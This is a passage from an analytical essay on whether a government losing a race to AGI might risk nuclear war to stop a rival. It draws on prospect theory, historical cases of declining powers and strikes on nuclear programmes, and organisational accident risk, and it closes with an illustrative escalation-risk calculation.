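This applies to the base case, where the figure of −40 originally meant that the leader was indifferent between subordination and a 40 percent chance of nuclear war. Under prospect theory, it must instead mean that subordination is objectively four tenths as large a loss as nuclear war, before any attitude to risk comes in. Nobody knows how to measure that. The thresholds above therefore illustrate how the theory works, but they can't be taken as accurate to two decimal places for a real leader.

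O'Neill proposed two definitions of risk attitude that need no such measure. The first applies to goals with separate parts, and counts someone as risk-seeking if they prefer an even chance of getting two desired things or neither to being sure of getting just one. The second is comparative, and supports claims such as that one leader accepts more risk than another, or more than the same leader did a year earlier. The comparative definition suits the question here fairly well, because an analyst doesn't need to know whether either threshold is above or below a neutral 0.40 to ask whether a leader grows more cautious after coming to accept a rival's lead.

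### From the laboratory to foreign policy

Political scientists took up prospect theory around 1990, largely because it seemed to explain why governments cling to losing positions. Farnham, Levy and colleagues collected early applications in *The impact of prospect theory on international relations theory*, from Roosevelt's conduct in the Munich crisis to Soviet policy towards Syria in 1966–67. In *The Political Implications of Loss Aversion* (1992), Jervis considered, among other things, when a leader in a crisis would strike first. In O'Neill's account of the argument, the danger is that a leader orders a strike when cutting their losses would be the better choice on a standard calculation. This is close to the choice in the base case, except that Jervis's leader fears an imminent attack rather than a slow decline.

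McDermott (1998), in *Risk-taking in international politics*, applied prospect theory to American foreign policy, including President Carter's failed attempt to rescue the hostages in Iran. McDermott also examined the Suez crisis of 1956, in which Britain and France intervened and the United States stayed out. Britain and France had a position to lose and took the riskier course, as the theory predicts. O'Neill replied that the comparison supports only the claim that they accepted more risk than the United States did. He also saw a bias in the literature's choice of cases, since most of the decisions that scholars label risky failed. An analyst might cite Kennedy's invasion at the Bay of Pigs as risk-taking but leave out his blockade of Cuba, which worked, and a sample chosen that way cannot show that losses cause leaders to gamble.

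The most developed account is Taliaferro's (2004) theory of great-power intervention. *Power Politics and the Balance of Risk* argues that great powers start risky interventions in distant regions because their leaders hate to lose relative power, status or prestige, and that they persist as losses mount, even taking risks against other great powers to keep a failing intervention going. His book *Balancing Risks* applies the theory to Germany in the Moroccan crises of 1905 and 1911, the United States in Korea, and Japan before Pearl Harbor. This motive closely resembles that of a government losing an AGI race. The interventions are less similar, because they began in places that did not directly threaten the great power's homeland, whereas an attack on a nuclear power's data centres puts the attacker's own cities at risk from the first day.

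Kahneman later wrote a chapter about war, *Hawkish Biases*, with the political scientist Jonathan Renshon. It lists loss aversion alongside other biases, such as overconfidence and the tendency to attribute an adversary's hostility to fixed character instead of circumstances. According to Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War*, they argue that such biases make wars more likely to begin and harder to end, and they illustrate the dislike of certain losses with a choice between losing $890 for sure and taking a gamble. The base case supports their argument when a leader sees decline as certain, but contradicts it when the leader has accepted the decline or thinks it only possible, so prospect theory by itself does not justify the general label "hawkish".

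Levy (1997), in *Prospect Theory, Rational Choice, and International Relations*, judged that the theory's laboratory findings had survived determined attempts by economists to attribute them to low stakes, unfamiliar tasks or a lack of practice. He was much less confident that they carry over to governments. Experimenters state the probabilities and usually offer one safe option, whereas leaders have to guess the probabilities and usually face risks even if they do nothing. The theory also describes individuals, so Levy thought it could be applied to a state's decisions only where one person dominates, as in Stalin's Soviet Union or Saddam Hussein's Iraq.

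Levy's hypotheses about bargaining are perhaps his most useful for analyzing an AGI race. People adjust to gains almost immediately and to losses slowly. A country that takes the lead in AI may soon regard the lead as its own, while the country it overtook still judges outcomes against its earlier position. Each would then see a compromise as a loss. Negotiators also tend to treat their own concessions as losses and the other side's as gains, which weigh less, so they demand more in return. The range of deals that both sides prefer to war would be narrower than in Fearon's calculation, though probably still wide between nuclear powers.

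Levy also expected that deterring a rival from making a gain would be easier than making it undo what it has already done. A demand that a rival never start a certain kind of training run should meet less resistance than a demand that it shut down a working system.

### Can an analyst fix the reference point in advance?

The standard complaint against applying prospect theory to foreign policy is that the analyst can pick the reference point after seeing what the leader did. Levy's example is Saddam Hussein's refusal to leave Kuwait in 1990–91. Perhaps he had already come to regard Kuwait as his, saw withdrawal as a loss, and gambled to avoid it. Or perhaps he still judged outcomes against his position before the invasion, found that position unacceptable, and thought the risk of war tolerable. Both accounts fit his refusal, so if the refusal is the only evidence for his reference point,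 the theory doesn't explain why he refused.

In the base case, an analyst can choose a reference point to fit the leader's decision. If a leader attacks despite believing that the risk of nuclear war is 45 percent, the analyst can say that he measured gains and losses from his present position. If he holds back at 20 percent, the analyst can say that he had already accepted subordination. A rational-state theorist can do the same by adjusting the value the leader places on subordination. An expected-value leader who puts it at −49 has the same threshold as the prospect-theory leader who puts it at −40, so a single decision will almost never be enough to distinguish the two models.

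The simplest remedy is to use the status quo as the default reference point. Kahneman and Tversky thought this right for most choices, and it leaves the analyst no discretion. It works best when the status quo is stable, and Levy warned that it is a poor guide when events move quickly. In an AI race, the status quo might mean today's gap in capabilities, the gap a year ago, or the country's continued independence whatever the gap. Independence is probably the safest choice for a decision about war, because it changes least from month to month and is what the country would lose if it were subordinated.

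Analysts could instead **look for stated aspirations**. People sometimes measure outcomes against what they expected or hoped to get, and governments publish strategies and targets that analysts can date. But officials choose their words for an audience. Levy noted that a participant in a debate may describe a choice as a loss because that description favours the option he already wants, in which case his preference produced the frame. Public statements made during a crisis are therefore weak evidence. Private statements made well before the crisis are better evidence, but analysts outside the government may not be able to get them.

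**Recent losses that the leader has not accepted** offer another guide. Kahneman and Tversky describe a businessman who has lost 2,000 and must choose between a certain gain of 1,000 and an even chance of winning 2,000 or nothing. If he hasn't come to terms with the loss, he sees the choice as one between a certain loss of 1,000 and an even chance of getting back to where he began, and is more likely to gamble. They also mention that bets on long shots increase during a day at the races. An analyst would therefore expect the greatest danger soon after a rival pulls ahead. But Levy found little in the literature on how quickly different people adjust, so an analyst could assume six months or six years, which leaves the length of the dangerous period largely uncertain.

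In the base case, the choice among these methods matters less than the complaint implies. Counting from the present gives a threshold of 0.49, and counting from a higher point, whether the leader hoped to reach it or recently lost it, gives 0.45. The two are close, and both are above 0.40. The result changes sharply only if the leader has wholly or mostly accepted subordination. An analyst therefore needs evidence, gathered before the decision, on whether the leader has given up on staying independent of the rival, but does not need to locate the reference point exactly. Defence plans that assume the rival's dominance or efforts to negotiate terms as a junior partner would suggest acceptance, while emergency spending to catch up would suggest the opposite.

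Even good evidence of this kind would not prove that the leader follows prospect theory, because a leader who has accepted subordination may have decided that it is not so bad. The clearest test is to keep the outcomes and probabilities the same and change only how they are described. Historians cannot do this, but experimenters can, even with politicians as subjects.

Advisers can also change how the choice is described. Kahneman and Tversky suggested that perhaps the most effective way to stop people gambling to avoid a loss is to state the choice in terms of final positions instead of gains and losses. A briefing that describes the country in ten years under each option might therefore lead to a more cautious decision than one headed "options to prevent the loss of our position", even if both contain the same forecasts.

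## Have leaders facing decline actually chosen war?

No leader has faced the choice in the base case, but many have watched a rival overtake their country, and several have considered bombing a rival's nuclear programme before it could produce a weapon. Although each decision shows only whether a leader would accept the risk as he saw it at the time, together they give some idea of when decline leads to war.

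### How often declining powers fight

MacDonald and Parent (2011), in *Graceful Decline?*, tested the belief that a declining great power has few options short of preventive war. They called a decline acute when a great power fell in the ranking by share of world economic output and stayed down for at least five years, and found eighteen such cases since 1870. Their Belfer Center policy brief on the study, *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, gives the results. In 11 to 15 of the cases the declining power retrenched, meaning it cut its commitments to match its means. War broke out around the time the declining power was overtaken in only one to four cases, or 6 to 22 percent. Declining powers were also 26 percent less likely than the average great power to start a dispute with another state.

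By contrast, the Belfer Center's better-known *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, which accompanies a later book by Allison, lists sixteen rivalries between a ruling and a rising power over the past 500 years, twelve of which ended in war. Much of the difference between the two counts probably comes from the choice of cases. Allison's list contains only major challenges to a ruling power, and people are more likely to remember such a challenge if it ended in war. MacDonald and Parent included every case in which a power fell in rank, however quietly it happened. A war between two rivals also doesn't show that the declining one started it, or that it did so because it feared decline.

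MacDonald and Parent found that the faster a state fell, the more it retrenched and avoided disputes, which seems to contradict Powell's argument about fast shifts in power. Both can be true if even the fastest economic declines were slow by Powell's standard. That is likely, because losing a place in the economic rankings seldom suddenly changes the odds of a war. The eighteen cases are therefore good evidence about ordinary decline but weak evidence about the sudden decline that AGI might bring.

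In *Decline or Renewal?*, a review of the book that grew out of the study, Zelikow (2019) objected that output is the wrong measure of decline because leaders respond to what they believe about it. The book's list omits Germany in 1914, whose leaders were deeply worried about Russia, and includes no American decline, although American officials considered preventive war between 1949 and 1954. Zelikow would have listed every occasion when a country seriously debated its own decline. He still expected that a list three times as long would support the book's main argument, that decline is usually manageable.

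His Chinese examples suggest that even the same leader can respond to decline in different ways. During the famine of the Great Leap Forward and its aftermath, Mao's government broke with Moscow, attacked India and later sent troops to support North Vietnam. After the Cultural Revolution had weakened the country again, his government retrenched and sought better relations with the United States.

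Declining states were also more likely to recover if they retrenched. Six of the fifteen states that MacDonald and Parent counted as retrenching later regained their former rank, and none of the states that refused to retrench did. A government that loses an AGI race could take comfort from this only if it expected a second chance, which a rival with a decisive strategic advantage could deny it. The record therefore offers little reassurance to a leader who believes the loss would be permanent.

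### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Bombing a nuclear programme is a closer parallel to attacking an AGI programme, since both aim to deny a rival a particular source of power. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) collected every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear facilities. They found little support for the idea that fear of retaliation or condemnation deters attackers. States were more likely to attack when they thought the target might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively after acquiring them. A history of violent conflict between the two states was also a strong predictor. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), the journal version, reported a coefficient of 2.845 for this history (standard error 1.006), and other researchers have since reproduced both numbers from the original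 data.

The study covers only targets without nuclear weapons, so it doesn't prove that threats of nuclear retaliation would fail to prevent a war over AGI. It shows that some governments will risk conventional retaliation, which is a much smaller risk than the one in the base case.

Even against such targets, attacks outside a war have been rare. Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012) counted two such attacks since 1941, both by Israel, on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. Governments have considered many more. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes how Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant that India abandoned at the last minute. It also quotes William Perry, the American defence secretary during the 1994 crisis over North Korea's programme, as later saying that the United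 States had been "prepared to risk a war to stop it".

Fuhrmann's survey includes one attack on the nuclear facilities of a state that already had nuclear weapons. In 1991 Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona plant and missed by a wide margin. Iraq was already fighting an American-led coalition, so the case is weak evidence of how a leader at peace would decide whether to start a war. Several governments have considered such an attack in peacetime, but none in the survey carried one out.

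The attacks on Iran fit the same pattern. Israel struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined in, bombing the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a site near Isfahan. On 28 February 2026 the two countries began a wider war on Iran. Iran had no nuclear weapons either time. The BESA Center's *Israel's Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* connects Israel's strikes on all three countries to a long-standing policy of stopping enemies from acquiring nuclear weapons, regardless of distance, diplomatic consequences or expected retaliation. The rational unitary state model explains this fairly well, because Israeli leaders saw a very large danger in waiting and almost no risk of nuclear war in attacking.

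Fuhrmann and Kreps argued in 2012 that an attack on Iran was less likely than news coverage implied, partly because Iran and Israel had never fought a direct war and partly because Iran had spread its facilities over many sites. But the two countries exchanged missile and air strikes in 2024, and in 2025 Iran was attacked even though its facilities were still dispersed. In an AGI race, dispersing data centres might likewise lower the chance that an attack succeeds without persuading a frightened government that it isn't worth trying.

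The attackers struck Iran again within nine months, which also illustrates Leventoğlu and Slantchev's point that a strike may leave the original problem in place. In Iraq, a strike made the problem worse. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), reports that Iraq had not intended the reactor to make plutonium for bombs, and that Israel's raid provoked a much more determined weapons effort. Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapon when the 1991 war interrupted that effort. In her view, strikes work best against a programme in its infancy and may speed up an advanced one. An AI industry close to AGI would be a very advanced target.

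Governments seem to prefer smaller attacks. Horschig's *Turning a Blind Eye* covers preventive attacks on nuclear programmes from 1942 to 2023 and finds that assassination is the most common method, ahead of airstrikes, sabotage and cyberattacks, and that the overall trend is upward. *Unfair Fights*, a study of power shifts caused by new nuclear programmes, finds that preventive conflict becomes more likely the stronger the declining state is at the outset, and that a rising state that draws level with its rival is not especially dangerous. If that holds for AI, a superpower is more likely to attack a weak latecomer than another superpower.

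### Six decisions that separate the models

The decisions below give some evidence of why leaders chose as they did, which a count of cases can't provide. For these six, documents or later events show something about what the leaders expected.

| Decision | What leaders expected from waiting | Could the target reply with nuclear weapons? | What they chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1914 | A Russia too strong to resist within a few years | No | To back Austria-Hungary and risk a European war |
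| Japan, 1941 | Dwindling oil and a forced retreat from China | No | War |
| United States, 1949–54 | A Soviet Union able to destroy American cities | At first barely, later more | An arms build-up |
| United States, 1963–64 | A Chinese bomb | No | To let China test |
| Soviet Union, 1969 | A growing arsenal in a hostile neighbour | Yes, with a few weapons | Threats, then talks |
| Soviet Union, late 1980s | Falling further behind the West | Yes, with thousands | To accept decline |

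**Germany in 1914** is the standard example of preventive war. Russia had begun a military build-up due to finish in 1917. According to a diary that Zelikow quotes, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg talked with an aide on the evening of 7 July 1914 about Russia's rapidly growing power and Austria-Hungary's weakness. Germany had just promised Austria-Hungary its support against Serbia. Zelikow thinks Bethmann was trying, rather thoughtlessly, to strengthen an ally that evening, not planning a preventive war. Fear of decline made the gamble look acceptable, and a calculating state with Germany's beliefs might have taken it. But the rational model does not explain how a quarrel in the Balkans became an invasion of Belgium and France. Explaining that requires the organisational model, because the German army's war plan did not allow for a war against Russia alone.

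Leaders in Germany's position may take one limited step that leads to the next, without ever asking whether to start a major war. Zelikow adds that Russia's recovery was as much to blame as Germany's fear, because Russian ministers had backed down in earlier crises and now felt strong enough to stand firm.

**Japan in 1941** is the case that best supports prospect theory. The United States had cut off most of Japan's oil and wanted it to withdraw from China. Japan's leaders knew that American industry was many times larger than their own, and their naval staff could promise success only in the early stages of a war. The navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, compared the country to a patient who would slowly die without a dangerous operation. Japan's leaders had spent four years trying to conquer China and saw giving it up as a loss, and they took a poor gamble to avoid a loss that seemed certain.

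Models other than prospect theory can also account for Japan's decision to attack in 1941. A rational state that regarded withdrawal as ruin might have attacked too. In the organisational model, Japan attacked because the army would not give up China and the navy was reluctant to admit it could not win. Prospect theory is the better explanation because it shows why withdrawal looked so bad to leaders even though it could have returned them to the position they had held a few years earlier. In a race for AGI, a similar leader might see losing a recent lead as equivalent to losing national territory.

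Neither Germany nor Japan had to fear nuclear retaliation. **The American debate of 1949 to 1954** over preventive war took place as that fear was just beginning. The United States held a nuclear monopoly from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Gentile, in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, finds that the idea of striking first was widespread among American planners, although they wrote about it cryptically because it went against a national ideal of never doing so. *Historical Trends on Preemption* names Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill among those who saw a case for acting while the monopoly lasted. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to secure peace, and the government disowned the remark.

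In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89), the historian Marc Trachtenberg found this thinking at the highest levels of government. Eisenhower wondered in 1953 whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment, but he rejected the idea, and the United States built more weapons instead.

The United States had a large lead over the Soviet Union, expected to lose it and feared Soviet intentions, yet it did not attack. This is evidence against the view that a declining state attacks whenever it can. The rational model can still explain the restraint, since an attack would probably have meant a long war and the loss of Western Europe, while Soviet parity was bad but did not amount to subordination. Gentile's evidence suggests that public morality also mattered, which favours the domestic-politics model. Both models predict restraint here, so the case cannot show which explanation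 accounts for the president's decision.

**American planning against China's bomb** is much better documented. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to challenge a former official's claim that the idea had been only talk. One adviser recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese test might be the worst event of the 1960s. Another, William Foster, remembered him musing that an "anonymous airplane" could destroy the few Chinese facilities. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested, and replied that China would become more restrained once it had the bomb.

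Planning continued without him, and by December the Joint Chiefs of Staff had a plan for conventional bombing. Because it needed so many flights, they proposed studying a nuclear attack too. The CIA looked at dropping sabotage teams from Taiwan. Kennedy asked the Taiwanese leader's son whether 300 to 500 men could reach such distant targets without being shot down.

Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, was the first to work out how much a Chinese bomb would matter. His studies, from 1963 and 1964, cover nearly every term in the formula for the war threshold. He thought the bomb would not change the balance of military power in Asia, so the danger of waiting was small. He warned that an attack might miss unknown sites and would delay the Chinese program by only four or five years, and that China might strike back at Taiwan or at American bases. He concluded that the danger did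 not justify high military risks, and advised against an attack unless China first committed major aggression. President Lyndon Johnson let China test its bomb on 16 October 1964.

The rational model predicts this outcome, but it does not explain why the same government was much keener on an attack a year earlier. The facts about China had hardly changed, but Johnson had replaced Kennedy as president. Johnson wanted to avoid a confrontation before an election, and he had access to an analysis that Kennedy probably never saw. Burr and Richelson think nobody can know what Kennedy would have done. The case still suggests that a leader's first estimate of the danger, made in alarm and without a proper study, can be far too high.

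The Chinese case also shows how poor the information behind an attack can be. American analysts expected a plutonium bomb and concentrated on a suspected reactor at Baotou. China's bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou. Robert Johnson had said that plant might be impossible to complete, when it was already operating. A successful raid on Baotou alone would not have stopped the test. Officials could easily make a similar mistake if they had to judge from outside which of a rival's data centres was training the decisive system.

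Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969, and in August the Soviet Union threatened to attack the nuclear facilities of China, which already had the bomb. Fuhrmann believes that Soviet leaders seriously contemplated a strike, while Burr and Richelson leave open whether they meant the threat. In September the two prime ministers met at Beijing airport, and border talks followed. A rational state that wanted negotiations would have behaved in much the same way, since a threat is easy to make and can succeed without an attack. China had only a small and vulnerable arsenal, so even this case falls well short of an attack on a state with a secure second-strike capability.

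The Soviet decline of the late 1980s is the best evidence that a nuclear superpower can accept defeat in a long competition. Soviet leaders knew that their economy was stagnating and that the West was pulling ahead in technology. Mikhail Gorbachev withdrew from Afghanistan, announced large cuts to the army, let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall and agreed to a united Germany inside NATO. If the old empire was his reference point, prospect theory would have predicted at least one desperate gamble to save it. Defenders of the theory can say that his reference point had already changed, but they would need evidence of this from before 1989.

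Two models better explain the Soviet retreat from Eastern Europe. The first is that a rational state with thousands of nuclear weapons could lose Eastern Europe without losing its independence. The second is that the individual leader mattered, since some of Gorbachev's colleagues were appalled and tried to overthrow him in August 1991. The choice of leader probably explains more about how far and how fast the retreat went, while the arsenal probably explains more about why it seemed safe. If AGI could disable a nuclear deterrent, it would threaten that safety, and a leader who believed this would be in a very different position from Gorbachev's.

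### What past restraint implies about the war threshold

Leaders since 1945 have repeatedly declined to attack a nuclear-armed rival. This doesn't show that they would decline again over AGI, because in the formula for an expected-value leader, the willingness to risk war depends on how likely waiting is to lead to subordination. A leader who looked extremely cautious in the Cold War would therefore look quite reckless in an AGI race if subordination were much more likely. Suppose a leader gives subordination the base-case value of −40, sees a 5 percent chance that waiting will lead to it, and thinks an attack has a 40 percent chance of success. That leader's war threshold is about 0.8 percent. If the chance of subordination rises to 50 percent and nothing else changes, the threshold rises to 10 percent.

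The historical record fits both a leader who would never accept a serious risk of nuclear war and one who has not yet seen a danger large enough to justify it. These leaders would behave very differently in the future, but the past cases can't tell them apart because none involves two secure nuclear arsenals and a leader who expects total defeat. The cases are also few, and historians remember the dramatic ones best. Still, the record is evidence against the claim that decline alone drives states to war. Leaders who attacked usually expected a severe and lasting loss, and they almost always chose targets that could not destroy them in return.

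### Do politicians gamble like other people?

*Replicating Patterns of Prospect Theory for Decision under Risk* (Ruggeri et al., 2020) repeated Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries. The original results held for 94 percent of the questions, but the effects were often smaller. The pattern is therefore common among ordinary people, and the remaining doubt is whether experienced politicians share it.

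Linde and Vis (2017), in *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, tested members of the Dutch parliament using both gambles with real payoffs and hypothetical political decisions. The politicians departed from expected utility theory in the direction that prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people. The Dutch parliament has only 225 members, so the sample cannot have been large. *How politicians make decisions under risk*, another experiment, found that politicians also violated expected utility theory, but were less risk-averse over gains and less risk-seeking over losses than students.

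A small difference of this kind would matter in the base case. If a politician's sensitivity to losses and weighting of probabilities were a quarter of the way toward those of an expected-value leader, the war threshold when subordination is certain would fall from 0.49 to about 0.44. If they were halfway, it would fall to about 0.42, almost the same as the expected-value prediction.

Sheffer and colleagues found in *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018) that politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel were at least as prone to common errors as other citizens. The wording of a choice strongly affected the risks they took, and they were more likely than other citizens to keep investing in a failing project because of what they had already spent. That tendency could make it harder for a government to give up an AI race after spending hundreds of billions on it.

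In a standard test of how wording affects choices, participants choose between two programmes to fight a disease that threatens 600 people. Under the first, 400 people die for certain. The second offers a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that everyone does. Describing the first programme as saving 200 people doesn't change the outcomes, but it raised support for that programme from 22 to 72 percent in Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment. Sheffer and Loewen (2019) used this problem with 139 members of parliament, varying both the wording and whether the politicians were held accountable for their choice. Choices about lives are closer to decisions about war than choices about small sums of money are, but the lives in this problem are hypothetical.

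Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, combined 162 comparisons from experiments run on both political elites and the public. He concluded that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups decide. *In a League of Their Own*, which compares Dutch local politicians with students, also finds little evidence of a general gap, though the two groups differ under some specific conditions. A reasonable default assumption is that politicians respond to losses roughly as other people do, perhaps a little less strongly.

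That default rests on answers from legislators and local politicians, mostly in democracies, who responded alone and with little at stake. A president or party leader would decide after days of argument with advisers, and might have risen to that position because of an unusual attitude to risk. No experiment shows how such a person would treat a 5 percent chance of nuclear war.

Linde and Vis also found that votes appeared to matter more than policy in setting the Dutch politicians' reference point, a result that may carry over more easily. Analysts who apply prospect theory to an AGI race usually assume that a leader measures losses against the country's position in the world. A leader who measures them against his own political support could see a survivable national setback as a disaster, or accept a serious one calmly if voters did not blame him for it.

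## What if the state does not act as one decision-maker?

A president who orders an attack relies on what the intelligence services have reported and gets whatever the armed forces have prepared, whereas a legislator in an experiment gets exactly the gamble they picked.

### Routines and bargains

In Allison's organisational model, governments are too large for a president to oversee everything, so they divide the work among agencies that each follow rehearsed procedures. These procedures let thousands of people act together, but they also limit what a leader can order at short notice, and they continue without attention from the top. An analyst using this model looks for the routine that produced an action, which may have had a result nobody wanted.

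Bargaining among officials differs from organisational routine because everyone involved is pursuing an aim. In 1962 some of Kennedy's advisers wanted an air strike on Cuba and others wanted diplomacy, and the blockade drew support from both camps. Different advisers might have struck a different bargain. But during the blockade the navy hunted Soviet submarines mostly according to its doctrine, and would probably have done much the same under another defence secretary. Changing a routine like that means rewriting and rehearsing it before the crisis starts.

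### Routine dangers in the Cuban missile crisis

Organizational routines affected the Cuban missile crisis before Kennedy knew about the missiles. American officials decided on 4 October to photograph western Cuba, but the flight that found the missiles did not take place until 14 October. Allison blamed the delay partly on a dispute between the CIA and the air force over whose pilots should fly. When Kennedy's advisers asked about a small strike on the missiles alone, the air force offered a plan for about 500 sorties that also covered airfields, storage depots and the artillery facing the American naval base at Guantánamo.

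Scott Sagan (1993), a political scientist, searched military records for nuclear accidents and near-accidents in *The Limits of Safety*. Several happened during the crisis:

- On the night of 25 October, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence and sounded the sabotage alarm. The intruder was probably a bear. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.
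- On 26 October, the air force test-fired a long-range missile from Vandenberg in California because the test was on the schedule. Crews had just put nuclear warheads on other missiles at the same base.
- On 27 October, an American U-2 spy plane strayed over Soviet territory and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. The American fighters that went to protect it carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, which crews had loaded as part of the alert.
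- On 28 October, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba heading for Florida. Someone had been running a training tape just as a satellite came over the horizon.

No leader chose any of these risks. Most of the procedures were sensible on their own, and the danger came from how they interacted. Sagan used the incidents to compare two theories. According to the first, organisations can run hazardous systems almost without accidents if they invest in training and backups. According to the second, developed by the sociologist Charles Perrow, serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and that leave little time to correct a mistake. Sagan thought the nuclear record fitted Perrow's theory better, although none of the accidents had led to war.

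### What survives Bendor and Hammond's critique

Bendor and Hammond objected mainly to the logic of Allison's models. They sorted models of policymaking by whether each assumes one decision-maker or many, whether the decision-makers share goals, how rational they are and how much they know. Allison's organisational and bargaining models could both fall into the same category, in which many imperfectly rational and poorly informed people pursue conflicting goals. Allison later merged the two models, which Bendor and Hammond thought was a mistake before each had been properly defined.

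Bendor and Hammond also denied that simple rules make an organisation predictable. Allison expected an agency to do tomorrow roughly what it did today. But suppose an agency's decision each year is a number between 0 and 1, and if last year's number was x, this year's is 3.7x(1 − x). Starting from 0.4, the agency gets 0.89, 0.37, 0.86, 0.44 and 0.91. The series looks random, although the rule fully determines it. Real agencies have many rules, some of which conflict, and it is much easier to find one that fits an outcome afterwards than to predict which one the agency will apply. Bendor and Hammond therefore ask whether an analyst could have made that prediction.

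An organisation also need not share the limits of its members. When the US Navy developed the Polaris missile, several teams worked independently on the same key component. If each of n teams has a probability p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With three teams that each have a 50 percent chance, that is 87.5 percent. Backup checks on a nuclear warning should help in the same way.

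Sagan's evidence weakens that comparison, because backups are often not independent and can cause accidents. In January 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the American warning radar at Thule in Greenland. The bomber was a backup, there to confirm whether the base still existed if the radar went silent. If a bomb had exploded, the radar and the bomber would both have vanished, as in a Soviet attack.

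Allison's rational model was also a weak competitor because, as Bendor and Hammond point out, it ignored uncertainty and the other side's possible replies. In their small game, the Soviet Union wants to place missiles in Cuba only if American inspection is casual, and the United States wants to inspect closely only if the missiles are coming. Because neither side can settle on a fixed policy, each acts unpredictably, and either can be surprised without its bureaucracy having failed.

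Two of Allison's claims hold despite these criticisms. Leaders choose among options that agencies have prepared, and routines can produce events that nobody chose. An analyst of an AGI race probably can't predict which procedure will go wrong, but can ask how many procedures an attack would trigger.

### How agencies would shape an attack on an AI programme

Intelligence agencies would estimate q by judging feasibility, progress and intent. Suppose the evidence supports 70 percent on each point, given the ones before it, but analysts who fear missing a threat report 80 percent. The leader then sees a q of 0.51 instead of 0.34. If the attack has a 40 percent chance of success, this rounding up raises the war threshold from about 6 to about 10 percent without anyone lying.

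A poor judgement can also gain authority as it moves through an agency. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN in September, describes such a case. That spring, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to a summary of the CNN story, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about the ship, and it misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard report format, which apparently made them look like ordinary intelligence. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials checked the underlying material and stopped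 the operation.

This account rests on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. Feng (2026) notes in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* that CNN also could not find out whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government system. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. Biddle (2026) goes further in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, writing that the incident could have led to human extinction. Both claims are guesses about how China would have responded to a boarding that never happened. If the sources are right, the episode shows that a familiar format can keep people in a hurry from noticing weak evidence, and that a check can work but come very late.

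Military and cyber units would choose the means. A leader might want to disable one training site, but the only plan those units have rehearsed might begin with attacks on the rival's air defences and communications. The attacker would also want to watch the rival's nuclear forces for signs of retaliation. According to Bracken's *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026), AI now helps armed forces to track and destroy moving targets, including submarines, many missiles and groups of leaders. The rival could not easily tell whether the attacker was tracking its missiles as a precaution or preparing to destroy them.

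Nuclear forces would meanwhile raise their alert level by following set procedures. In October 1962, American bombers and missiles went to DEFCON 2, one step below full readiness for war. Their commander, General Thomas Power, announced the alert in an uncoded message that Soviet listeners could hear, a signal Kennedy's advisers had not planned.

If the United States were the target, private firms would be involved too, because they own most of the data centres and laboratories. A company's engineers would be the first to see sabotage and might mistake it for an ordinary fault. The company might also announce a foreign attack before the president had decided whether to acknowledge one, which would make it harder for either government to back down quietly. Firms also advertise their progress to investors, and a foreign intelligence service could mistake a sales pitch for evidence that AGI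 is close.

### Adding up the risk

Suppose a leader believes that an attack carries a 0.10 chance of nuclear war, counting only the chance that the rival's leaders decide to retaliate. The attack also sets off five procedures, and each adds a 5 percent chance of unplanned escalation. If the dangers are independent, peace requires avoiding all six:

True risk = 1 − 0.90 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.30

The procedures below are examples, and the 5 percent is an assumption.

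| Source of risk | How it could lead to nuclear war | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's leaders | They decide to retaliate | 0.10 |
| The attacker raises its nuclear alert | The rival expects a first strike | 0.15 |
| The rival disperses its mobile missiles | The attacker expects a launch | 0.19 |
| The strike plan includes communications | The rival loses contact with its nuclear forces | 0.23 |
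| Cyber units release code that spreads | A warning system fails or gives a false alarm | 0.27 |
| The rival's commanders may fire if they lose contact | One of them does | 0.30 |

A leader with a war threshold of 0.20 would order the attack given the first figure but not the last. The third procedure raises the risk above 0.20, as would five procedures at about 2.4 percent each. A leader with a threshold of 0.40 would attack in either case.

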